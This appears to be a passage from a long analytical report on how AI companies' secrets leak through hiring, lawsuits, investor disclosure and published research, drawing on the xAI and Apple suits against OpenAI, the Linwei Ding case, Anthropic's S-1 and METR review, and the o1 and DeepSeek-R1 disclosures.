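The evidence for a sense of ownership is weaker still. Moore and colleagues admit that they can't measure it well without interviews. They infer it partly because 60% of the entitled independents had helped develop what they took or had signed an agreement about who owned it. But a thief who knew the files weren't his might have signed the same agreement. The researchers also suggest that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to take their own work, but their figures suggest the opposite.

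The nearly even split between the groups also depends on how the researchers defined them. They classed all 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company as the work of ambitious leaders, because they treated an insider's attachment to another country as a kind of recruitment.

An earlier version of the study, *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009), covered 35 cases and excluded people who simply sold information. Its figures for entitled independents were similar, with 39% dissatisfied and 56% stealing within a month of resigning. Both versions draw on the same team's collection of cases, so neither independently confirms the other. The researchers warn against applying their findings to insiders in general.

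A third of the entitled independents used the stolen material to get a new job or help their new employer, but slightly more (37%) took it just in case. One man showed a lightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues recognised it.

### An engineer's presentation to OpenAI

xAI tried to hold OpenAI responsible both for files that its employees allegedly took and for what one of them allegedly revealed in an interview. In the summer of 2025, eight of xAI's employees left for OpenAI within a short time. xAI sued OpenAI that September, alleging that it had hired them to obtain trade secrets, including source code.

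The most important of the eight was Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, whom xAI had already sued separately. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted in writing that he took secrets. If he did sell the shares, he had less to lose by then from any harm to xAI.

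In its suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that a recruiter had exchanged messages with Li on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, while Li was downloading source code. Around the time of one download the recruiter wrote "nw!", though it is not known what the recruiter was replying to. Judge Rita Lin's first impression was that this did not show OpenAI had encouraged a theft, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), issued in January 2026. In February she dismissed the suit but let xAI try again, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

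xAI's new complaint concentrated on Li's job interview. It alleged that OpenAI had gone after him because he was responsible for reinforcement learning and post-training (the training that follows a model's main training) for xAI's Grok 4, and that OpenAI was behind in both. OpenAI usually asked candidates to present a past project. Li allegedly prepared slides on xAI's training recipes, on which methods had worked best, and on problems xAI had run into. The first slide bore the words "confidential material". The interviewers worked in the same field, so xAI argued that they must have realised what they were hearing.

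Lin dismissed this version as well on June 15, 2026. Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*:

- **OpenAI had not induced a disclosure.** Asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring. If that counted as asking for secrets, any employer could face a lawsuit for doing it.
- **OpenAI had no clear reason to know that it was hearing trade secrets.** xAI had not filed the slides or even alleged that Li displayed them, so Lin couldn't tell how much detail he gave. The interviewers might also have taken "confidential" to refer to Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep his recruitment quiet.
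- **Listening was not enough.** Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Lin followed earlier courts in holding that a company has to do something active to "acquire" a secret.

Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means that xAI can't bring the same claim again in that court. Lin found that xAI's allegations, even if true, were not enough to make OpenAI liable for what Li did, but she did not find that Li had kept xAI's secrets confidential.

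Under her reasoning, interviewers have little legal reason to interrupt a candidate who says too much. They run a risk if they ask for secrets or if their company later uses what they heard. Otherwise the candidate carries most of the risk. Clearer labels might change this a little. Lin contrasted Li's slides with a document in an earlier case that was marked "confidential", bore the name of the biotechnology company Genentech, and came with an instruction not to show it to others. Such a label would have been harder for OpenAI's engineers to misread, though it wouldn't help when a candidate speaks from memory.

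Proving that a rival has used a secret may be harder still. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler asks how xAI could have shown that a particular file had shaped one of OpenAI's models, when even developers can't fully explain how their models work. She describes a dispute over self-driving cars in which the judge relied instead on how quickly a start-up had made progress. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of its founders left a rival, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed that capability independently in that time. But AI developers release new capabilities so often that a suspicious jump would be hard to spot.

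Tishler also points out that xAI's success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. A court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. This protected whatever he had taken, but because he never worked at OpenAI, he could hardly have used xAI's secrets on its behalf.

### "Show and tell" at OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, making more specific allegations about job interviews. The case concerns hardware, such as circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that it does not centre on AI models. But the interviews Apple describes could happen just as easily in AI research.

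Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) also names OpenAI's hardware company, io Products, and two former Apple employees. One of them, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI allegedly also asked them for prototypes, design files, slides, and details of how they chose components and worked with suppliers. One candidate wrote that he "didn't know we could take those from the office".

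The other is Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI in January. Apple alleges that he found he could still open its network storage, downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, and helped a former colleague prepare for her own interview at OpenAI. He allegedly told her that another candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a secret Apple product. If that is true, candidates may have learned that discretion would make them look unprepared. A candidate facing such an interviewer would find little reassurance in von Hippel's remark that nobody wants to hire a person with a taste for betrayal.

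The request for parts may be less damning than it sounds. Anyone can buy an iPhone and take out its battery, and a designer who brings one to explain her work may reveal very little. It is unclear from the messages Apple quotes about parts whether they came from products already on sale or from prototypes, which would be harder to explain. Apple took much of its evidence from messages left on its own laptops and chose which ones to quote, so a court may see them differently in context.

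OpenAI denied the accusations, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". In early August it published private emails and messages. The Decoder reported that these showed Apple employees contacting Liu after he left, asking him technical questions and for help finding internal files. OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said that Tan's interviews had followed industry-wide standards and that the employee accused of theft had been trying to help a former colleague.

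OpenAI also blamed Apple for encouraging staff to open work documents through their personal iCloud accounts, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple's allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*. This practice would make it harder to separate private and company files when someone leaves. It might explain why a former employee still had old documents, but not why he would go back for new ones.

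The dispute grew in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 13 | A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable |
| October 14 | OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple |
| November 27 | OpenAI countersued Apple |

Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported that the judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken". Apple also won access to testimony from OpenAI employees, but not everything it had requested, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). The order speeds up the search for evidence but does not decide the case.

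Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that OpenAI made its October allegation while asking for time to investigate. In its countersuit, OpenAI accused Apple of taking secrets and of going after suppliers that work with both companies, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI also alleged that Apple sets up departing employees so that it can accuse them of theft. Both companies' accusations remain unproven.

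Apple's complaint includes some of the allegations that Lin found missing from xAI's. xAI said only that OpenAI had asked Li to present a project, and that engineers in his field should have recognised a secret. Apple says that OpenAI asked for particular objects and documents, and that some of the interviewers had worked at Apple and used its internal code names. A judge who shared Lin's view of the law could still find that such conduct went beyond routine questions about past work.

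### What recruiters and profiles give away

Recruiters can also leak secrets to candidates. According to xAI, Li talked to OpenAI's head of research about where he would fit best, and OpenAI arranged for him to meet leaders of its post-training and reinforcement learning teams. xAI complained only about what Li had told OpenAI. But Li never joined OpenAI, so anything he learned about its teams went to an outsider.

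Suppose a developer describes its plans for a new kind of model to ten candidates and hires one. The other nine now know the plans, and most of them work for rivals. The developer could withhold the details until a candidate accepts, but a more open rival may recruit that candidate first. A safer pitch would cover the pay, the computing power and the colleagues, and leave out the method the team hopes will work.

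A company's choice of whom to recruit can also suggest where it is weak. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted Li because OpenAI was behind in his field. That claim helped xAI's case and may be wrong, but a rival could draw a similar conclusion if a company's recruiter approached five of the rival's experts on one technique and nobody else.

Job advertisements reach far more people than interviews do. An advertisement for an engineer to "cut the cost of models that watch live video" reveals what the project is building. "Engineer, model efficiency" would attract many of the same applicants and reveal less.

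Employees' online profiles can also reveal sensitive information when combined. One profile may show only that an engineer has worked on chips since March, but fifty could show how large the chip team is and when it began to grow. Apple lists project assignments and collected information about its staff among its trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to decide whom to recruit.

Code names are meant to hide a project, but an outsider who learns one can use it to draw out more information. Apple alleges that Tan used one in an interview to ask, "What's the plan?" for an unannounced product. A candidate who hears the right name may assume that the interviewer already knows the rest. Tan had learned Apple's code names by working there, but a stranger could get one from a careless CV and use it the same way. Employees can avoid this by describing the kind of work they do without naming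 the project.

### Employers that don't exist

Some recruiters have no job to offer. Moore and colleagues describe an employee looking for work who met a man online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send him her employer's confidential information, but he kept asking as their friendship grew, and she gradually sent him more. The researchers think people in her position find it hard to stop because they have already put so much into the plan and someone else is depending on them.

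Xu Yanjun's invitations to lecture in China worked similarly, but a sham interview has some advantages over a lecture. The candidate expects detailed questions, wants to answer them well, and may expect to be asked for slides or a sample of her work. The impostor can also interview as many people as he likes without hiring anyone, then change his company's name.

A fake recruiter can ask for secrecy without giving himself away, because real recruiters want it too. Li reportedly believed that a nondisclosure agreement prevented him from naming his future employer. Apple alleges that Tan warned new hires not to say where they were going, so that they could stay at Apple for as long as possible. A candidate who suspects that a recruiter is fake may hesitate to ask her company's security staff about him, because asking would reveal that she is looking for another job. If the staff promise not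 to tell her manager, she is more likely to ask.

She can also check for herself by finding the company's number independently and calling it. That would expose someone who pretends to work for a well-known developer. It would be less useful against a company that an intelligence service has set up for the purpose, because the company would have someone to answer the phone.

One case among 48 isn't enough to establish how common such approaches are. A candidate who hears nothing more after a sham interview will probably assume she didn't get the job, and her employer may never learn the interview took place.

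### Moving between rivals

The lawsuits give some idea of how many people have moved. Besides the eight who left xAI, Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, many of them building hardware. Well-known researchers also move between the leading AI developers, as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper did in June 2026.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many secrets left with the employees. xAI accused two of the eight of copying source code, and one of those was Li, who never started at OpenAI. Lin found no allegation of any specific act by two of the others. Apple's complaint describes only a few of the 400 in detail. Apple could see messages on its own devices but not what people said or did at OpenAI, so it may have missed a lot. Even so, it would be unfair to treat each departure as a leak.

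California law protects employees who change jobs. It rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, accepted by some other American courts, which holds that an employee in a very similar new job is bound to use her old employer's secrets. One reason is that the doctrine would work like a non-compete clause. An employer in California has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

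Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California. He said that Silicon Valley grew up there partly because state law lets people leave for a competitor. But he added that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees had brought confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

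Job mobility can help a field by letting people go where their skills are most useful. Someone who has seen how two companies solve a problem may find a better solution than either. Researchers can leave an employer that treats them badly or ignores their warnings, and new companies can find experienced staff. OpenAI made a related argument in court, accusing Apple of using its lawsuit to hinder a potential rival and discourage Apple employees from leaving. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but a lawsuit against one former employee could well frighten others who have taken nothing.

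The history of Silicon Valley is better evidence that job mobility helps an industry grow than that it makes AI safer. An engineer who changes jobs without breaking any rules may still shrink a careful developer's lead over its competitors, or she may put her skills to better use by leaving a careless developer.

It can also be hard to separate her skill from her old employer's secrets. Apple claims its "negative know-how", the knowledge of approaches it has tried and rejected, as a trade secret. Suppose a researcher knows from her last job that a certain design breaks down in large models. At her new company she advises against it, and her team saves three months. She has copied nothing and may not have mentioned the old experiment, but her advice might still count as misappropriation, because the law forbids using a trade secret without the owner's consent. To prove it, her old employer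 would first have to find out why her new company never tried the design.

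## Fundraising and disclosure to investors

A developer raising money faces Arrow's paradox, much as a job candidate does. Investors pay more for a company they think is ahead, but the best evidence of that lead may be something the company would rather keep secret. Unlike a candidate, the company must also disclose some information under securities law, and as it grows, its audience expands from a few fund managers to anyone with an internet connection.

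### Who hears what

An American AI developer that raises money privately and then lists on a stock exchange will usually go through these stages:

| Stage | Who sees or hears it | What the law demands | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pitch | Investors the company chooses | No false or misleading statements about anything important | Almost everything else |
| Data room, a store of accounts, contracts and technical documents | A few serious investors, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement | The same | Whatever the investors will do without |
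| Confidential draft filing | Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator | A draft of the full public filing | Little from the SEC, but everything from the public for a while |
| Public filing | Everyone, including rivals | Finances, risks, major contracts and other material facts | Training methods, and some details of contracts |
| Roadshow, a series of meetings to sell the shares | Mainly large investors | Claims that agree with the filing | Anything the filing could leave out |
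| Earnings call | Everyone | Nothing misleading, and no private hints to favoured investors | Most plans and methods |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company can remove terms from a contract it files if they are not material and it normally keeps such information private. But it can't use secrecy to mislead investors. For example, if it tells them that its next model is nearly ready, it can't leave out that the last training run failed.

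Submitting a confidential draft of an IPO filing mostly delays disclosure. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft, and it filed publicly in October. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company has to publish its filing and every earlier draft at least 15 days before the roadshow. A company that abandons its listing before then can keep its drafts private.

A listed company also has to follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. If an executive tells a fund manager over dinner that the next model is months ahead of schedule, and the news is material, the company has to make it public. If the executive let it slip by accident, the company has to do so promptly. The rule doesn't apply if the listener has agreed to keep the information confidential.

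This rule stops a company from sharing secrets with only a few friendly investors, so the company has to choose between telling nobody and telling its rivals too. A cautious company will say less, while one that badly needs a higher share price may say more. The rule applies only to senior officials and people who regularly deal with investors, so it doesn't stop an engineer from boasting to another engineer at a party.

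A developer that keeps a new training method secret may raise less money from investors. Suppose it sells $10 billion of new shares without mentioning the method, and investors pay 3% less than they would have if they had known about it. Its silence costs $300 million. But if describing the method would have let rivals catch up, at a cost to the company of $1 billion, it was still right to keep quiet.

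But the people who decide what to disclose may not bear all the consequences. Someone who sells her own shares in the offering benefits immediately from a higher price, while the damage from a lost lead falls on whoever owns the shares later. Anthropic's offering includes shares from existing holders as well as new ones, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it first sells shares to the public.

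### Linwei Ding's search for investors

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole secrets from Google while he was trying to start his own company. He told investors that he could copy Google's technology.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains large AI models. The Wire China, which reported on his trial, described a long and disappointing job search. From 2021 to early 2022, a recruiter put him in touch with six companies in China, one of which thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. In May 2022 he spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of the start-up Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer. Ding began uploading Google's files to a personal account that month. By April 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer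 Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

In August 2022, after Ding had accepted the job, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left a job. This is partly true, but Ding still worked for Google and had already copied the documents.

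That winter he went to investor meetings in China for Rongshu. According to the 2024 indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, potential investors heard that he was the chief technology officer and owned 20% of the company. In April 2023 he and Yuan met three well-known funds, none of which invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, said it saw demand for the product but wanted a deeper explanation of how it would work, to judge whether the plan was feasible.

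A careful investor would ask for that, and nothing in the message suggests that Sinovation wanted Google's secrets. But Ding's main qualification was his work at Google, so a better answer might well have included some of those secrets. Investors, like interviewers, can draw out secrets without meaning to.

Ding then started his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invested $300,000 in each start-up for a 7% stake. The application asked for a demonstration video and two references. Prosecutors said that Ding recorded himself explaining technology that Google had built, and put the video where anyone with the link could watch it. An executive at MiraclePlus watched it. Prosecutors also said that Ding faked one of his references by opening an email account in the name of a Google vice president he had never met. The day before MiraclePlus was due to call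 this reference, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program.

He got in, and in November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He claimed on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. A company document quoted in the indictment said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

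Around the same time, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that such programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Ding wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. He was using the same experience to win over both investors and officials, but promised each group that he would put it to a different use.

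The slides would have been of little use to an engineer. Ding used them to advertise his knowledge of Google's system without explaining how it worked, and he exaggerated his importance, since he was a mid-level engineer. The video may have revealed more. The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the stolen files to anyone. An expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files, though the defence had hired him to assess this.

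### How Google found out, and what the courts decided

Google's monitoring nearly missed Ding because he had pasted text into a notes app and then turned the notes into PDF files, which removed the labels that Google's software looked for. In early December 2023, the company noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. Ding was secretly in China, and an intern was swiping his badge at the office at his request. When an investigator called him, Ding said he wasn't looking for another job. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

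A few weeks later somebody outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Security staff suspended his access within an hour of the tip. Ding had to advertise himself to raise money, and this exposed him after monitoring had failed to catch him. A person who shares a secret privately with one investor runs much less risk of being caught.

In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted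 of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quoted him as finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. He upheld the theft convictions, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

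That month the State Department also sanctioned his investor, MiraclePlus, along with Zhisuan and three related entities, and barred Americans from buying significant stakes in them, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Investors who fear sanctions have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from, though at the moment many have more reason to ask how it works.

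The Justice Department presented the case as spying for China. After the acquittal, the case looks more like the thefts by departing employees that Moore and colleagues studied, except that Ding was trying to win over investors as well as an employer. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding "wanted more in his career than what he had". When one of his staff posted a photograph of the team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would become historic, like Google's or Apple's. He probably wanted money and recognition. A successful start-up would have brought him both, so the case can't show which mattered more.

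### What the 2026 filings revealed

A company that lists its shares has less choice than Ding had about what to tell investors. In its S-1, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic disclosed far more about its finances than it had ever told the public.

Computing power got the most attention. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that the company planned to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) both put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the $567 billion and $800 billion totals presumably count different things. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that a November 2 filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

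Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He described its core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

Some of Anthropic's figures came out through another company. In May, SpaceX disclosed in its own S-1 that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for access to two of its computing clusters. InterCapital reported that the contract runs until May 2029 and that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out that the deal became public through SpaceX's filing while Anthropic's was still confidential. Nvidia's keynote about GPT-4 was a similar case, but a conference speaker can leave a number out, whereas SpaceX may have been legally required to disclose a customer that paid it $15 billion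 a year.

OpenAI will probably list next year, according to Parekh, but its audited accounts for 2025 have already become public without any filing. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its net loss as $60.4 billion. Almost half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. The accounts could have come from an employee, an investor or anyone else with a copy. This is a weakness of data rooms, because a confidentiality agreement does little to stop a leaker nobody can identify.

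| What became public | What a rival might infer | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion | Anthropic expects demand to keep growing fast and will compete for chips for years | How much is for training models and how much for serving customers |
| Its $131 billion in hand | It could survive a long price war | How much of the money it has already promised to suppliers |
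| Its contract with SpaceX | It needed a lot of computing power quickly, and could lose it in 90 days | Which models it trains there |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | OpenAI depended heavily on one supplier in 2025 | What OpenAI learned from its experiments |

A rival could also try to estimate how many chips the SpaceX payments cover. Assuming a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, or about $1,460 a month, $1.25 billion would pay for roughly 860,000 chips for a month. At $4 an hour, it would pay for half as many. This rough estimate is useful for judging how big Anthropic's next model might be, but it wouldn't help anyone train one.

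Developers usually keep figures like these secret, even though they don't reveal training methods. Investors now know Anthropic's total commitments but not the cost of any particular model, which seems a reasonable limit on disclosure.

### What Anthropic would not let METR publish

Anthropic was much stricter about its research. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other developers.

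Readers can't check which of these figures is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had agreed in advance that Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

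Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that learned which uses of AI had saved Anthropic's researchers the most time could copy them within weeks. But a company also has other reasons to keep such evidence private, and one episode suggests that a company may keep information secret even when it would be of little use to a rival.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the less certain private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Knowing that the answer was "about two" and not "less than two" would not help a rival train a better model, but the difference matters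 a good deal to someone trying to judge how fast AI is advancing or whether Anthropic has reached one of its own warning levels.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

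So investors and the public learned the conclusion, while METR saw much more of the evidence. This is one way around Arrow's paradox, because a trusted outsider can examine the secret and vouch for the claim without revealing the secret to everyone else. It works only if readers trust the outsider, and METR itself was uncertain how to interpret much of what it saw. Each outsider who sees the evidence could also leak some of it, although a small team of evaluators adds little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees.

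### Why companies can't just say less

If filings and pitches help rivals, a developer might prefer to reveal nothing. Investors would then have to rely on the developer's word, which can be false, as Ding's reference was. MiraclePlus could have checked that reference without exposing any of Google's technology, by calling Google's switchboard to find out whether the vice president had ever met Ding.

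Investors in a large developer especially need to know about its obligations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company has to pay for its computing power even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. An investor who bought shares without knowing that would be taking a much bigger risk than she realised, and she can understand that risk without knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

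Securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares, so it does little to meet the different needs of the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz similarly thought the filing played down the technology's danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. A company's lawyers have good reason to write at length about anything that might lower the share price, but much less reason to discuss harm that would fall mainly on the public.

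People outside the company may need to know how fast its models are improving, what dangerous things they can do and whether its safeguards work. Much of this can be public without giving away a training recipe, but some of it still helps rivals. If the company truthfully says that AI has doubled the pace of its research, rivals learn that the investment is paying off. Anthropic accepted that loss of secrecy when it let METR publish its estimate, and the amended filing shows that it could tell investors about the same trend without giving them the measurements.

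## What a rival gains from a disclosed detail

A leaked detail harms a developer only if a rival can use it. Learning the size of GPT-4 would change little about what a rival's engineers do, but learning that a promising design breaks down in large models could save them months of work. The value of a detail also depends on what the rival already knows and what it has the resources to try.

### Six grades of detail

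The best-documented examples come from reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI launched the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a long paper on its training.

| What the rival learns | AI example | What it saves the rival |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | o1 did far better at mathematics than earlier models by reasoning for longer | Doubt about whether to start |
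| Which direction works | OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning | Testing other approaches |
| Which directions failed | DeepSeek described two approaches that had disappointed it | Repeating the failures |
| Exact figures | DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 on 512 chips for about 198 hours | Trial runs, and guesses about the budget |
| A full recipe | DeepSeek's paper covers the training stages, the rewards and the kinds of data | Most of the design work |
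| Practised skill | An engineer can tell early on that a training run is going wrong | Years of practice |

Suppose a rival is considering six ways to build a reasoning model, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. If the rival tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 3.5 tests on average, or seven months. If it hears that two of the six fail, the average drops to five months. If it hears which one works, it needs only two months.

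Learning that the idea can work makes this search much more worthwhile, even though the rival still has the same six approaches to test. A rival that gave the idea a 30% chance would expect to spend 10.5 months on the search, because it would usually test all six and find nothing. Many managers would use their chips for something else. Once a competitor has shown that one approach works, the search takes seven months on average and is sure to succeed.

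A leak saves a rich rival less time. With enough chips and people, the rival could test all six approaches at once and finish in two months, so the leak would mostly save it money. A rival that has already picked the right approach gains nothing from hearing which one works, but it may badly need one exact figure.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI chose to reveal that o1 was possible and roughly which approach had worked. Its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard mathematics exam for American school students with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought better. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time to think.

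The charts may have helped rivals more than the sentence about reinforcement learning did. They suggested that a developer could get better results by using more computing power, which a manager would want to know before committing thousands of chips.

OpenAI did not explain how it had rewarded the model or what data it had used. It also showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. A rival could have trained its own model on the raw text. OpenAI did publish a few examples of the raw text in the launch post.

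OpenAI's researchers soon began to discuss o1 in public. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an OpenAI talk posted on October 4, three of them described how the model learns to break problems into steps and correct its errors, which the launch post had already covered. Three others recalled on an investor's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, that the direction had looked promising but how to pursue it had never been clear.

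Experts still had trouble working out the method behind OpenAI's o1. The AI newsletter Interconnects initially suggested that OpenAI had rewarded each step of the reasoning separately and that o1 searched among possible next steps as it answered. Its later post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* gives a simpler explanation, in which the searching happens only during training, as a normal part of reinforcement learning. A rival who trusted the first guess might have lost months, so a partial disclosure can mislead as well as help.

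### What DeepSeek took from o1

DeepSeek had released a smaller preview of R1 by November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. *Reasoning Revealed* notes that the preview, unlike o1, showed users its reasoning steps. The full model followed in January.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's o1 as the first model to improve its results by lengthening the chain of thought. DeepSeek had already published the algorithm it used to train R1, group relative policy optimisation, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

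The algorithm is short enough to explain over dinner:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. Simple rules score each answer, for example by giving 1 point if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

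If one answer in four is right, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. With this method, the experimental version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 71% on the exam that OpenAI had used to test o1.

Guo and colleagues also described what had not worked. They had tried rewarding individual steps and using a form of tree search inspired by the Go program AlphaGo, but neither scaled up well. These were close to the techniques that Interconnects had first attributed to o1, so disclosing the failures could have saved other developers a good deal of effort. DeepSeek added that the techniques might still work for someone else.

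The gap of only four months may mean that OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek a great deal, but several other explanations fit the same dates.

Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* dates the first leak about the project to November 2023, ten months before the launch. People outside OpenAI knew it as Q* and later as Strawberry.

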